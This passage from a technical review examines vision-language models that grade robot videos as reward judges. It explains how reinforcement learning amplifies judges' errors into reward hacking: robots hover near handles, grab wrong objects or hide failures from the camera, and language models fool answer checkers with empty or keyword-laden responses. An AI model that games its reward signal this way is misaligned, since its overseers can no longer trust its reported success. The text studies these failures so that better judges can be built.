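The question put to a model matters too. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that some models understand a video better than their written grades suggest. Their method presents the claim that the video shows the robot completing the task, and reads off the probability that the model's next word will be "True". The reward after t frames is the logarithm of that probability:

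r_t = log P("True" | the video up to frame t, the instruction)

A probability of 20% gives a reward of about −1.6, and 80% gives about −0.2.

Chen and colleagues recognise successes by combining the rise in the odds of "True" over "False" between the beginning and the end of the video with the odds of "Yes" over "No" for the whole video. They tested this on 279 recorded attempts, 150 of them successful. The AUROC was 0.965 with a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL and 0.939 with an 8-billion-parameter version. The specially trained Robometer scored 0.930.

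An older method asks the model to write a progress figure for each frame in a shuffled set. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUROC of only 0.728. Much of what looks like poor vision can therefore come from the way people ask for the answer. The new method is also sensitive to how the question is formatted. When Chen and colleagues put the question in standard chat formatting, using the same videos and model, the rank correlation between the score and the order of the frames in successful videos fell from 0.945 to 0.500.

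### What judges tend to get wrong

Lee and colleagues examined three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained to reason about robots and estimate their progress. In one recording, the instruction was to pull a drawer out. The gripper came close to the handle and then fell away to the right, and the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5 although the drawer stayed closed.

When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the video, it correctly named the objects on the table, including a can of green beans, but wrongly described fingers closing around the handle and pulling. They suggest that it had partial evidence and filled in what usually happens in such a scene. The description came from a separate question, so it may not reflect how the model reached its grade, but it contains the same mistake.

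This judge mistook nearness for contact. Contact can be hard to see, but the judge didn't need to see it, because the drawer in the picture was still closed. The opposite mistake occurred in another recording, where the robot opened the drawer but the judge gave it 2 out of 5. The judge's description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, apparently ready to grasp it.

In the third case, the robot had to pick up a toy monkey and move it on top of a yellow towel. In the last frame it was still holding the monkey above the towel, but the model again gave it 5 out of 5 and described the monkey being placed. This is less certain to be a misreading, because Lee and colleagues call the hovering obvious in one passage and the final frame ambiguous in another. If the toy's height is unclear from the image, a better model would not be enough to fix the error.

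Averaging the errors in grades can also make such a mistake look small. The benchmark's grading instructions give letting go of an object as an example of a requirement that can be minor, and missing one minor requirement lowers the grade by one. A judge that gives 5 instead of 4 is therefore off by as much as one that gives 2 instead of 1. For someone who wants the monkey on the towel, the first error is far worse, because the judge counts a nearly finished task as finished. The three cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the model makes each mistake.

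Judges also reward the right action on the wrong object, as when Robometer confused one drawer with another. The picture shows which object the robot moved, but the judge has to check that object against the instruction. Chen and colleagues found a possible reason for this error when they tried a different score, the probability of the instruction's words given the video. That score worked less well, and they suspect that merely seeing an object in the video raises the probability of its name. If the instruction is to peel an apple, an untouched apple on the table already makes the word "apple" more likely.

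Their main method is better at this, though far from perfect. They scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions, then rescaled the scores so that those for each video and for each instruction added up to 1. The correct instruction received an average of 0.42 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.15 with Robometer, compared with 0.05 for random scores. In a related test on 150 successful attempts, replacing the correct instruction with one from another task lowered the average reward from −1.68 to −5.04, so the probability of "True" typically fell to about a thirtieth of its original value. However, an instruction from another task is often easy to reject, and distinguishing two drawers in the same cabinet is a harder test.

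Training can make a judge rely more on the instruction. Most large collections of robot recordings contain almost only successes, and a judge can do well on those without using the instruction. Lee and colleagues therefore kept the video of a successful attempt and changed the instruction. If the video showed a robot putting a pepper in a pot, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on a shelf, for which the video deserves partial credit, or to clean the pot, for which it deserves none. They also cut successful videos off before the robot had finished. When they trained the smaller RoboReward model without either kind of example, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

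### Failures missing from the recordings

These artificial failures make good training material, but many of the benchmark's test items come from the same process. Each shows a robot that was doing some task properly, so few of them are attempts that merely look successful. About a third of the test recordings come from another source, where people graded real attempts by robot policies, including failures. GPT-5's average error was 1.03 grades on these recordings and 0.80 on the rest, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 1.23 and 0.83. The scenes and cameras also differ, so the origin of the failures may not fully explain the larger errors.

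Du and colleagues came closer to the conditions of training when they tested their judge on agents with unfamiliar behaviour, and its accuracy held at 85%. But Rocamonde and colleagues point out that Du's team did not use reinforcement learning to train a policy on the judge's verdicts. The new agents had therefore not been pushed towards behaviour that this particular judge would misread.

Even a very good result on recordings leaves rare mistakes untested. Chen and colleagues' test contained 129 failures. If the judge mistakes one failure in a thousand for a success, a sample of that size has only about a 12% chance of including any such failures. A policy that fails several thousand times in training would very probably produce some of these.

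## How training turns a judge's errors into behaviour

A judge's mistake becomes a policy's behaviour when four conditions hold together:

1. The judge scores some failures highly.
2. The policy sometimes produces those failures.
3. They score higher than the executions they would replace.
4. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent.

Call a failure that the judge scores highly a look-alike. If there are no look-alikes, a policy can't gain by failing.

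Training can't reinforce a look-alike that the policy never produces. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language models and automatic checkers, reports that a policy too weak to produce the text that fools a checker can't exploit that checker. This protection can end during training, because training can create new behaviour as well as change how often old behaviour occurs. Luo and colleagues found both effects when they retrained an entire robot policy.

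Whether a look-alike scores higher than the outcome it replaces depends on both the policy and the judge. If the judge scores look-alikes slightly below successes, a robot that usually fails would still raise its average score by producing them, but a robot that usually succeeds would lower its own. Some policies can also replace only certain outcomes with others. In one stacking task, the robot picked a cube by its position, so it could stack the wrong cube only in place of the right one.

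Finally, training has to optimise the judge's score strongly enough for the policy to exploit the judge's errors. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes agents trained only on a vision-language model's scores, with the true reward logged for comparison. Both the scores and the true reward rose, and no reward hacking appeared within the training budget. This is good evidence that an imperfect judge can be useful, but it doesn't show whether longer training would have had the same result.

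### The rule for training with a KL penalty

Training often includes a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting behaviour. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective for language models trained on human preferences, and it carries over to executions. If π₀ is the starting policy, π the trained one and r(τ) the judge's score for an execution τ, training looks for the π that maximises

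average of r(τ) − β × average of log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)),

with both averages taken over the executions that π produces. The second average is the KL divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The number β sets the price of change, so a small β means strong optimisation.

At the best policy, shifting a sliver of probability from one execution to another can't bring any gain. The quantity r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) must therefore be the same for every execution the policy can produce. Solving for π gives

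π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each execution keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. An execution that had probability zero keeps it.

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Adding up the executions that share an outcome, such as "success" or "wrong drawer", gives

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (mean reward of the outcome − overall mean reward) / β).

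So under weak optimisation an outcome grows exactly when its mean reward exceeds the overall mean. Luo and colleagues use this condition for robots. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived it for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so it grows as optimisation gets stronger.)

Training makes a behaviour more common when the judge scores it above the policy's average. A judge can therefore rank successes above failures that look like successes and still make both more common, because both score far above the fumbling that an untrained policy mostly does.

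### A worked example

Suppose a policy starts with 15% successes, 15% look-alikes and 70% plain failures. The judge scores them .64, .61 and .20, for an overall mean of about .33. At β = 0.5, multiplying the three shares by exp(1.28), exp(1.22) and exp(0.40) gives 0.54, 0.51 and 1.04. Dividing by their sum, 2.09, gives new shares of 26%, 24% and 50%.

The shares are invented, but the scores .64 and .61 are real. Luo and colleagues report them as Robometer's mean scores for one drawer-opening policy's successes and wrong-object failures, respectively. For another starting policy, on a second drawer layout, the means were .63 for successes and .70 for wrong-object failures. The table applies the rule to both pairs of scores and keeps plain failures at .20.

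| Scores | β | Successes | Look-alikes | Plain failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Success .64, look-alike .61 | 0.5 | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| Success .64, look-alike .61 | 0.1 | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Success .64, look-alike .61 | 0.02 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Success .63, look-alike .70 | 0.5 | 24% | 28% | 48% |
| Success .63, look-alike .70 | 0.1 | 32% | 65% | 2% |
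| Success .63, look-alike .70 | 0.02 | 3% | 97% | 0% |

With the first pair of scores, successes and look-alikes both increase as long as there are plain failures left to convert. At β = 0.1, the success rate has nearly quadrupled, but look-alikes have nearly tripled, which someone tracking only the success rate would miss. The .03 advantage of successes starts to matter only when plain failures have almost disappeared. That last stage can't be relied on, because real scores within each outcome vary by much more than .03.

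With the second pair, success also rises, from 15% to 24% and then to 32% at β = 0.1, before falling to 3%. Someone who stopped at β = 0.1 would report that training had doubled the success rate.

The same rule shows how much the starting policy matters. If the policy trained against the first judge instead begins with 90% successes, 5% look-alikes and 5% plain failures, the overall mean score is about .617. This is just above the look-alikes' .61, so weak optimisation makes look-alikes rarer even though the judge is no better.

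With the second judge, if only one execution in 10,000 is a look-alike at the start and plain failures make up the difference, look-alikes reach about 2% at β = 0.02, instead of 97%. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the change in a behaviour's share is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its starting share, so a behaviour that is almost absent barely grows. But rarity only delays the growth, and at β = 0.01 the same look-alikes would reach 42%.

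Real training only approximates this rule. The network may be unable to represent the best policy, training may stop before reaching it, and the policy may generalise to executions it has never produced before. Luo and colleagues ran several experiments to test how well the rule predicts the behaviour of trained robots.

### Do the errors average out?

Random errors largely do, as with the people who compared short clips. Suppose a judge accepts a fraction a of failures and rejects a fraction b of successes, entirely at random. Failures then earn a on average and successes earn 1 − b, so success stays ahead by

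J = 1 − a − b.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, failures earn 0.2 and successes 0.7. Training is slower than with a perfect judge, but it heads in the right direction whenever J is positive. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the reversals. But tolerance varies, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

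Even random errors by the judge limit the success rate a policy can reach when training includes a KL penalty. If the errors shrink the gap in average reward between success and failure to J times its original size, the effect on the optimal policy is the same as raising the penalty coefficient β to β/J. For a policy that starts at 15% success with β = 0.2, training against a perfect judge that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure raises success to 96%. A judge with J = 0.5 raises it only to 68%, and longer training doesn't help because the penalised objective reaches its maximum there.

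Errors that the policy can reproduce don't average out, as the hand in front of the camera showed. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such errors with random ones in a controlled experiment with text. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, and planted errors in a checker that knew the right answers. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Then they made the checker accept every response that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

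The models changed the rest of their answers as well as inserting the word. Those rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. Those rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a computer program, followed by an arbitrary number as the supposed output. The damage therefore depended on what else changed along with the rewarded feature. Egashira and colleagues measured this by checking whether responses with the feature were better or worse than average under the correct checker. Common features led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare features that went with worse answers tended to die out on their own.

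The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how the trained models turned out. In one test, the checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept errors in only one of those directions. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, apparently because it pushed their answers all the way in that one direction.

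Some errors recur without being exploitable, because they depend on the task and not on what the policy does. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of programming problems with incomplete tests that accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out tests didn't suffer, and the errors didn't spread over 800 training steps. A visual judge that misjudges one particular drawer, whatever the robot does with it, might be equally harmless to the rest of the policy, though the robot would learn nothing useful about that drawer.

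### Does a stronger penalty prevent it?

If strong optimisation causes the problem, a higher β should help, and it does limit the damage. In the second half of the table, the policy succeeds 24% of the time with the higher β and 3% of the time with the lower one.

But even under weak optimisation, the same outcomes become more common, and the penalty only reduces the size of the increase. At β = 2, the first judge in the table would raise successes from 15% to 17.5% and look-alikes from 15% to 17.2%. The penalty suppresses both increases because nothing in it distinguishes successes from look-alikes. In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures grew with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so gentler optimisation only slowed the growth.

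As an exception, a strong penalty can prevent look-alikes from becoming more common if their scores vary. The table assumes that all executions with the same outcome get the same score. Suppose instead that nine in ten look-alikes score .10 and one in ten scores .90. Their mean is .18, below the overall mean of about .26 if the rest of the first judge's scores stay the same. With a strong penalty (β = 0.5), look-alikes fall slightly, from 15% to 14% of executions. With a weaker one (β = 0.1), those that score .90 become common enough to raise the look-alikes' share to 56%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction can reverse in this way. Someone who checked only the mean scores would therefore miss the danger of relaxing the penalty.

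Shapira and colleagues also derive a more selective remedy for language models, which subtracts just enough reward from the unwanted behaviour to stop it growing while changing the trained policy as little as possible. This requires a way to recognise the behaviour. For a visual judge, that means reliably detecting look-alikes, which would already be most of the work of building a better judge.

### False positives and false negatives

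Raising the score at which a judge declares success usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Most of the evidence suggests that false positives do more harm. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) trained a robot arm to reach target positions and randomly reversed some of the rewards. The arm learned the task even when it missed a very large share of the rewards it had earned, but its performance fell sharply as undeserved rewards increased.

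Those errors were random, so a policy couldn't have exploited them. A likely reason for the difference is that failures far outnumber successes early in training. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed. A judge that misses 10% of successes rewards 9 attempts, all successful. A judge that accepts 10% of failures rewards 109, of which 99 are failures. J is 0.9 in both cases, but the second policy is trained on much noisier rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a programming experiment with the same pattern. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when the errors were mainly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mainly false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

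The most direct comparison for image-based rewards is *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It trained agents in three game environments with rewards from a model that measured how well their behaviour matched written instructions. These agents did worse than agents given a bonus just for reaching unfamiliar situations, by 49% with one reward model and 41% with another. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent had to collect a key and escape, the model rewarded falling off cliffs.

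To separate the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues built artificial rewards from the game's own records. One version left out a given percentage of the deserved rewards. The other gave every deserved reward and added a small bonus of 0.1 for reaching places that covered the same percentage of the map. The undeserved bonuses did more harm than the missing rewards. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since a tenth of the map contains many more places than a tenth of the goals. Huang and colleagues also concede that their environments may exaggerate the harm because real rewards in them are extremely rare, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore.

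Their remedy was to give a reward only once, only above a high threshold, and to reduce it for instructions the model seemed to recognise too often. Averaged over the three environments, this improved one of the two reward models by 67% and the other by 22%, although both did worse in one of the games. *VLAW* (2026) takes a similar approach to robot videos. Its judge was too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no, so the method accepts an execution only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This markedly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled executions.

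A threshold works if the judge is less confident about its mistakes than about real successes. If look-alikes score .70 and successes .63, raising the threshold to .65 removes the successes and keeps the look-alikes. Lin and colleagues instead rewarded the robot only when its image matched the goal image exactly. They argue that this rules out false positives, which is true if two different states never produce the same image. Almost no attempt would earn this reward, so during training they also relabelled attempts as though the image the robot had reached were the goal. Using colour and depth images, a robot trained this way learned to push a rope into a given shape.

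False negatives can also be harmful. Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both recovered only because they could find a way around the error. If a checker rejects every answer to a class of problems, a model can learn nothing from them. A visual judge that never recognises success at one workbench would have the same effect.

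### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A judge with a low average error can still be unsafe to train on. Luo and colleagues cite a general result by Fluri and others (2025) that a reward model can have low prediction error and still lead to high regret after optimisation, where regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. Suppose a policy attempting a hard task produces 0.1% successes, 1% look-alikes and 98.9% plain failures, and the judge's only error is to score look-alikes the same as successes. The judge is right 99% of the time, but under the KL rule, equal scores keep the ratio of successes to look-alikes at one to ten, however long training continues. Once the plain failures are gone, the policy still fails 91% of the time.

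A more useful test would combine the judge's errors with the policy's habits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried this with judges of text, not images. Their judges were language models that compared a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 kinds of empty answer, Lyu and colleagues computed its exposure before training:

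exposure = responses per training step × share of responses of this kind × share of them the judge accepts.

An answer's exposure is the number of undeserved rewards that the policy would initially collect from it at each step. With 256 responses per step, an empty answer that makes up 2% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that makes up 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The first should therefore become common sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

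The policy was a small language model that almost never produced empty answers by itself. They made up only 19 of 174,760 responses, and three training runs without intervention led to no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted empty answers in a preliminary round of training, with each kind making up 0.3% to 4% of the examples. Exploitation followed in 12 of their main runs. In all 12, the kind of answer with the highest exposure took hold first. The kind that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only 6, and the kind that the policy produced most often did so in only 2. Six further runs planted just two kinds of answer, picked so that the predictions would disagree, and exposure predicted the result correctly in all six.

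Two other results fit the conditions at the start of this section. First, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these, the judges that could be fooled initially accepted about a fifth of the policy's responses, so an accepted empty answer had a large advantage over the policy's other responses. On easy problems they accepted almost two thirds, so the advantage was much smaller. Second, in several runs a new kind of empty answer later displaced the original one. In each case the judge accepted the new kind more often, as expected once the two were competing with each other rather than with honest attempts.

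A more accurate judge is not necessarily harder to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers with the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. This happened because the empty answers the policy produced fooled the more accurate judge more easily.

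It is too early to apply these figures to robots. The study used a single small policy, without a KL penalty, and planted the flaws instead of waiting for them to arise. The method also requires a list of possible flaws to count, which earlier work had supplied for text judges. With a camera and a robot arm, someone would have to make the list by watching the starting policy's failures and sorting them by kind, and it wouldn't include failures that first appear during training.

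## Robot policies that score high and fail

Nobody can list every flaw a robot policy might exploit, so one way to test a judge is to train a policy on its scores and measure the true outcome separately. Schroeder and colleagues did this for 40 tasks, such as opening drawers, pressing buttons and picking up cans, in four simulators and on a real robot arm. Each policy started with random movements and no demonstrations, and its only reward was the judge's score.

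SOLE-R1 introduces a judge of the same name, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. At each time step, the judge writes a short account of what has changed and estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. The reward is this estimate, capped at both ends and rescaled. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 was the judge and 5 when Gemini was. Policies trained with reward models that give a score without written reasoning, including Robometer and RoboReward, almost never succeeded outside one of the simulators.

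An execution counted as a success if the robot met the goal at any time step, even if it lifted a can and then dropped it. A policy with a true success rate near zero therefore almost never reached the goal, even briefly. The simulated results come from three training runs per task, but each real-robot result comes from a single run, so luck could explain some of the differences between the real-robot results.

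SOLE-R1 received images from an external camera and a camera on the robot's wrist, while GPT-5 and Gemini received only the external view. Leaving out the wrist view probably helped the two general-purpose models. In a preliminary test on ten simple tasks, they did worse with it added, and on the real robot they sometimes reported several robots when both views appeared in one picture. Policies still found ways to exploit Gemini, even though its prompt also asked for a conservative estimate when in doubt.

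### Perceived against true success

Schroeder and colleagues plotted the results for each judge with one point per task. The horizontal axis shows the final policy's perceived success, which is the highest progress the judge reported during an execution, averaged over executions. The vertical axis shows the highest true reward, averaged the same way.

If the robot has learned a task and the judge is accurate, the point falls at the upper right of the plot. Reward hacking appears at the lower right, where the policy scores high but fails, and most of the failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models were there. Most of SOLE-R1's failures were at the lower left, where the policy gets too little reward to learn from. In these cases, the robot tended to hover near an object, tap a handle repeatedly or keep grasping the same thing, and its scores stayed low.

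The plot is useful for diagnosis because the two kinds of failure need different remedies. Someone who saw only a success rate of zero might make the judge more generous, which would help a robot that gets too little reward but make hacking worse.

It has two weaknesses, though. First, perceived success is a maximum, so a single frame that the judge scores too high is enough to raise it. Suppose a judge gives a high score to one frame in twenty at random. An execution of twenty frames then has a 64% chance of at least one high score, even if the policy has learned nothing about the judge. Comparing the final policy with the starting policy would correct for this, because only an increase during training shows that the policy has learned to produce high scores.

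Second, a policy that never comes near the goal would end up at the lower left even with a perfect judge, so a point there doesn't prove that the judge is at fault. For many of SOLE-R1's failures of this kind, Schroeder and colleagues found a low correlation between the predicted and true rewards within executions, which suggests a problem with the judge. A more direct check is to train another policy on the true reward and see whether it learns the task.

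### What the judges got wrong

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 executions by hand and assigned each failure to one main type of error.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear from the views | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on appearances that go with success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
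| Hallucinated success | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Hallucinated success means the judge reported a success that the images contradicted. For example, a judge mistook an object hidden from view for one the robot had lifted, or a gripper near an object for one that had grasped it. These are misreadings in the sense used earlier. Relying on appearances is a milder error, such as giving credit when the gripper is close to a handle but has not pulled it. With SOLE-R1, this error usually led to moderate scores rather than a confident report of success.

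Each column gives shares of one judge's failures, so a judge that rarely hallucinates has larger shares elsewhere. SOLE-R1 still stands out for missing brief events when hallucinations are excluded, at 37% of the remaining failures compared with 24% for GPT-5. A button press or latch release can fall between two frames the judge receives, or change very few pixels. The robot then gets no credit for a step it has completed.

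The sample covers all the methods together, and the paper doesn't report how many executions came from each judge, so differences of a few points mean little. The reviewers also belonged to the team that built one of the judges. The gap between 9% and 35% or more is still large enough to take seriously, especially since it fits the pattern in the plot.

### Teaching a judge about failure

To find out what made SOLE-R1 harder to fool, Schroeder and colleagues retrained it without some of its training material and repeated the robot experiments.

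The most informative result concerns failed attempts. To make its simulated training videos, the team inserted random actions at different stages of expert demonstrations, so that the robot missed the object, lost its grip or dropped the object on the way to the target. The robot then recovered in some of these attempts and failed in others. The team calculated the correct progress for every frame from the simulator's true distances between gripper, object and goal.

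One version of the judge learned only from near-expert videos, with some segments played backwards to show progress being undone. Policies trained with this version exploited it substantially more often. They hovered near target objects, lined things up without finishing the task, or hid the failure from the camera.

Reversed videos are a poor substitute for real failures because they contain only situations a competent robot passed through. A reversed video of an expert opening a drawer shows the drawer closing, but never a gripper pulling at the air beside the handle. A judge trained without such failures may score this one as high as the moment just before a proper grasp.

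Liang and colleagues found something similar when they developed Robometer. They first trained it on 1,709 successful demonstrations from a simulator. On unfamiliar tasks, its final scores for successes and failures differed by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 1,929 failed attempts, which they made by adding noise to successful ones, increased the gap to 0.46. In two tasks, policies also learned faster when the judge was trained on failures too.

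These failures are still accidents. Random disturbances make the robot miss a handle in many ways, but unlike training against the judge, they don't favour misses that look like successes. This may explain why authentic failures reduced hacking without eliminating it.

Removing the written reasoning instead made the judge's scores flatter and noisier. They stayed level for long stretches and did not reflect small but essential steps such as closing the fingers, and more policies failed for lack of a useful signal. Removing general training data about spatial relations and changes between images reduced success and increased hacking. Without that data, the judge was more sensitive to the camera angle and the scene's appearance, so it could more easily mistake a partly hidden object for a grasped one.

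### A nut that never reaches the peg

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) tracked perceived and true success while training a simulated robot to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The judge, an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters, received the task instruction and answered 1 for success or 0 for failure at every time step. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task in any of the five runs.

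The training method first trains one policy to imitate demonstrations, then trains a second by reinforcement learning. At each time step, both policies propose an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher expected reward. If the judge rewards an unfinished task, the robot can therefore abandon competent behaviour it has already learned.

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge's network unchanged and rewrites its instructions before the policy starts training. In simulation it needs three demonstrations:

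1. Cut each demonstration off after every time step, to produce many short clips. A person or the simulator labels each clip as finished or unfinished.
2. Give a second vision-language model the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that it judged wrongly. Ask for a better instruction.
3. Test the new instruction on all the clips and keep it if its score improves.
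4. Repeat this 100 times in each of ten separate searches, and use the best instruction found.

The score in the third step is

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

The factor of 0.01 makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising successes. Rejecting one more percentage point of the unfinished clips raises the score as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them. An instruction that makes the judge answer 0 every time scores 1.00, and a perfect one scores 1.01. Searches often got stuck at such instructions, so the method runs ten searches.

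The best instructions eliminated false positives on the clips, as the table shows for four tasks. As in the discussion of random errors, J is the share of successes accepted minus the share of failures accepted, calculated here from the reported rates.

| Task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | J, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% | 0.74 → 0.69 |
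| Square nut onto peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% | 0.32 → 0.07 |
| Round nut onto peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% | −0.05 → 0.15 |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% | 0 → 0.41 |

The third row is the task in which the robot never succeeded. With the original instruction, the judge accepted unfinished clips about nine times as often as finished ones. J was negative, so even random errors at these rates would have sent training in the wrong direction. In the stick task, the original judge rejected everything, so a policy that relied on it would have received no reward.

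In the first two tasks, the new instruction lowered J, yet the policies trained with it did better. The improvement was clearest for the can, where the original judge often reported success as soon as the robot had picked the can up. If the errors had been random, the original judge's higher J should have led to faster learning. But a policy can learn to repeat the lift, so removing that one error was worth losing almost a third of the deserved rewards. The comparison isn't exact, because the rates come from clips of demonstrations rather than the policies' own attempts.

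### What the new instructions achieved

In the main experiments, Gumbsch and colleagues queried the judge once per attempt, at the end. They trained policies on four tasks in one simulator, with ten runs each, and the rewritten instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the original ones. When pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Even policies trained on the true reward peaked at only about 60% to 80% success in these tasks, so the judge does not account for all of the remaining failures.

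On a real arm, the task was to put a lid on a pot, with the lid already in the gripper. After about 100 attempts, the policy trained with the new instruction had a success rate 20% higher than the one trained with the original, and about equal to that of a policy trained on the true reward. These are averages of three runs. The "true" outcome was itself an approximation, since it depended on whether the gripper was within about 3 cm of a target position, not on whether the lid sat properly on the pot.

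Some of the new instructions are sensible clarifications. The one for the can tells the judge to check that the can is fully inside a compartment and that the gripper has let go. Others are odd, such as one for the mug that requires a small green dot near the coffee machine's spout. Two alternative instructions for closing a box require the robot to lift the box off the table, which isn't part of the task, and another instruction describes a blue stick as red. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such descriptions match the way the model perceives the scene. Policies trained with different instructions for the same task reached similar success rates.

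This kind of instruction works as long as the extra condition goes together with success. Every clip in the search came from a successful demonstration, so the unfinished ones showed competent work in progress, not a robot that had gone wrong. The near-expert version of SOLE-R1 had the same gap in its training and was easier to exploit. The judge had no false positives on the clips, but this doesn't show how it would treat failures unlike anything in the demonstrations. Gumbsch and colleagues also warn that the instructions could fit the demonstrations too closely if the visual conditions change.

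They also tested simpler ways of improving the judge, and none helped. A version with 32 billion parameters performed as well as the smaller one or worse. Policies also did worse when the judge had to explain its answer, received the whole video instead of five frames, or received an example of a successful attempt for comparison. Reasoning did help SOLE-R1, but that model had trained on over a million worked examples of reasoning about robot videos, which is a much stronger intervention than asking a judge without that training to explain its answer.

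### The wrong object in a cluttered scene

Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with Lee and colleagues' RoboReward on a real robot arm. They started from a general robot policy called π₀, which already succeeded in 20% of attempts, and trained it with each judge for 10,000 time steps. The judge also determined when the robot had finished.

On the single-stage task, the success rate rose to 55% with RoboReward, compared with the 85% reported earlier for Robometer. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward frequently giving the maximum reward to a robot that was doing something other than the task, such as picking up the wrong object.

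When the judge also ends the attempt, a mistake like this rewards the policy for the wrong object and stops the robot before it can go on to the right one. In a two-stage task, the judge also decided when to move on to the second stage, so a false success could leave the robot working on the second stage with the first unfinished. Training with RoboReward left the success rate on this task at 20%, while training with Robometer raised it to 70%.

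Each rate comes from 20 test attempts. On the single-stage task, one policy succeeded 17 times and the other 11, and a gap at least this large would appear in about one comparison in twelve even if the two policies were equally good. The gap on the two-stage task, 14 against 4, is much harder to attribute to chance. These attempts measure only how well a trained policy performs, not how much the outcome would vary if the training were repeated. The paper's summary figure, that Robometer was 2.5 times as successful, is the average of the ratios for the two tasks, which are about 1.5 and 3.5.

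Robometer's training, like RoboReward's, included successful videos paired with the wrong instruction. In half of Robometer's pairs, the video and the instruction came from the same collection of recordings, so that the judge couldn't rely on the background to tell the tasks apart. Robometer was better than RoboReward at rejecting the wrong object, but Luo and colleagues found that it still confuses one drawer with another.

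### Every team's judge wins

Each of these papers reports that its own method beats its rivals, but their rankings conflict. Lee and colleagues found that RoboReward trained a real robot better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 and Gemini were the strongest rivals to SOLE-R1, well ahead of RoboReward. Gumbsch and colleagues could not train a successful policy with RoboReward, though they tried its grades in three forms, including a plain yes or no. They suspect that a judge trained on real robots doesn't transfer well to their simulator.

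Some of the disagreement probably comes from the starting policy. Robometer did very well with a policy that already succeeded one time in five, but badly in most of Schroeder and colleagues' tasks, where the robot began with random movements. A judge has to separate good attempts from bad ones when the policy is fairly competent, but with a random policy it has to detect much smaller differences, such as a gripper moving slightly closer to a handle. RoboReward gives each attempt a single grade, which is little help to a robot whose attempts all deserve a 1.

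Teams also know their own method best and can adjust it until it works. The failures they report are still informative, because a judge that gives full marks for the wrong object is flawed no matter who tested it. The size of one judge's lead over another is much less reliable until a team with no judge of its own repeats the tests.

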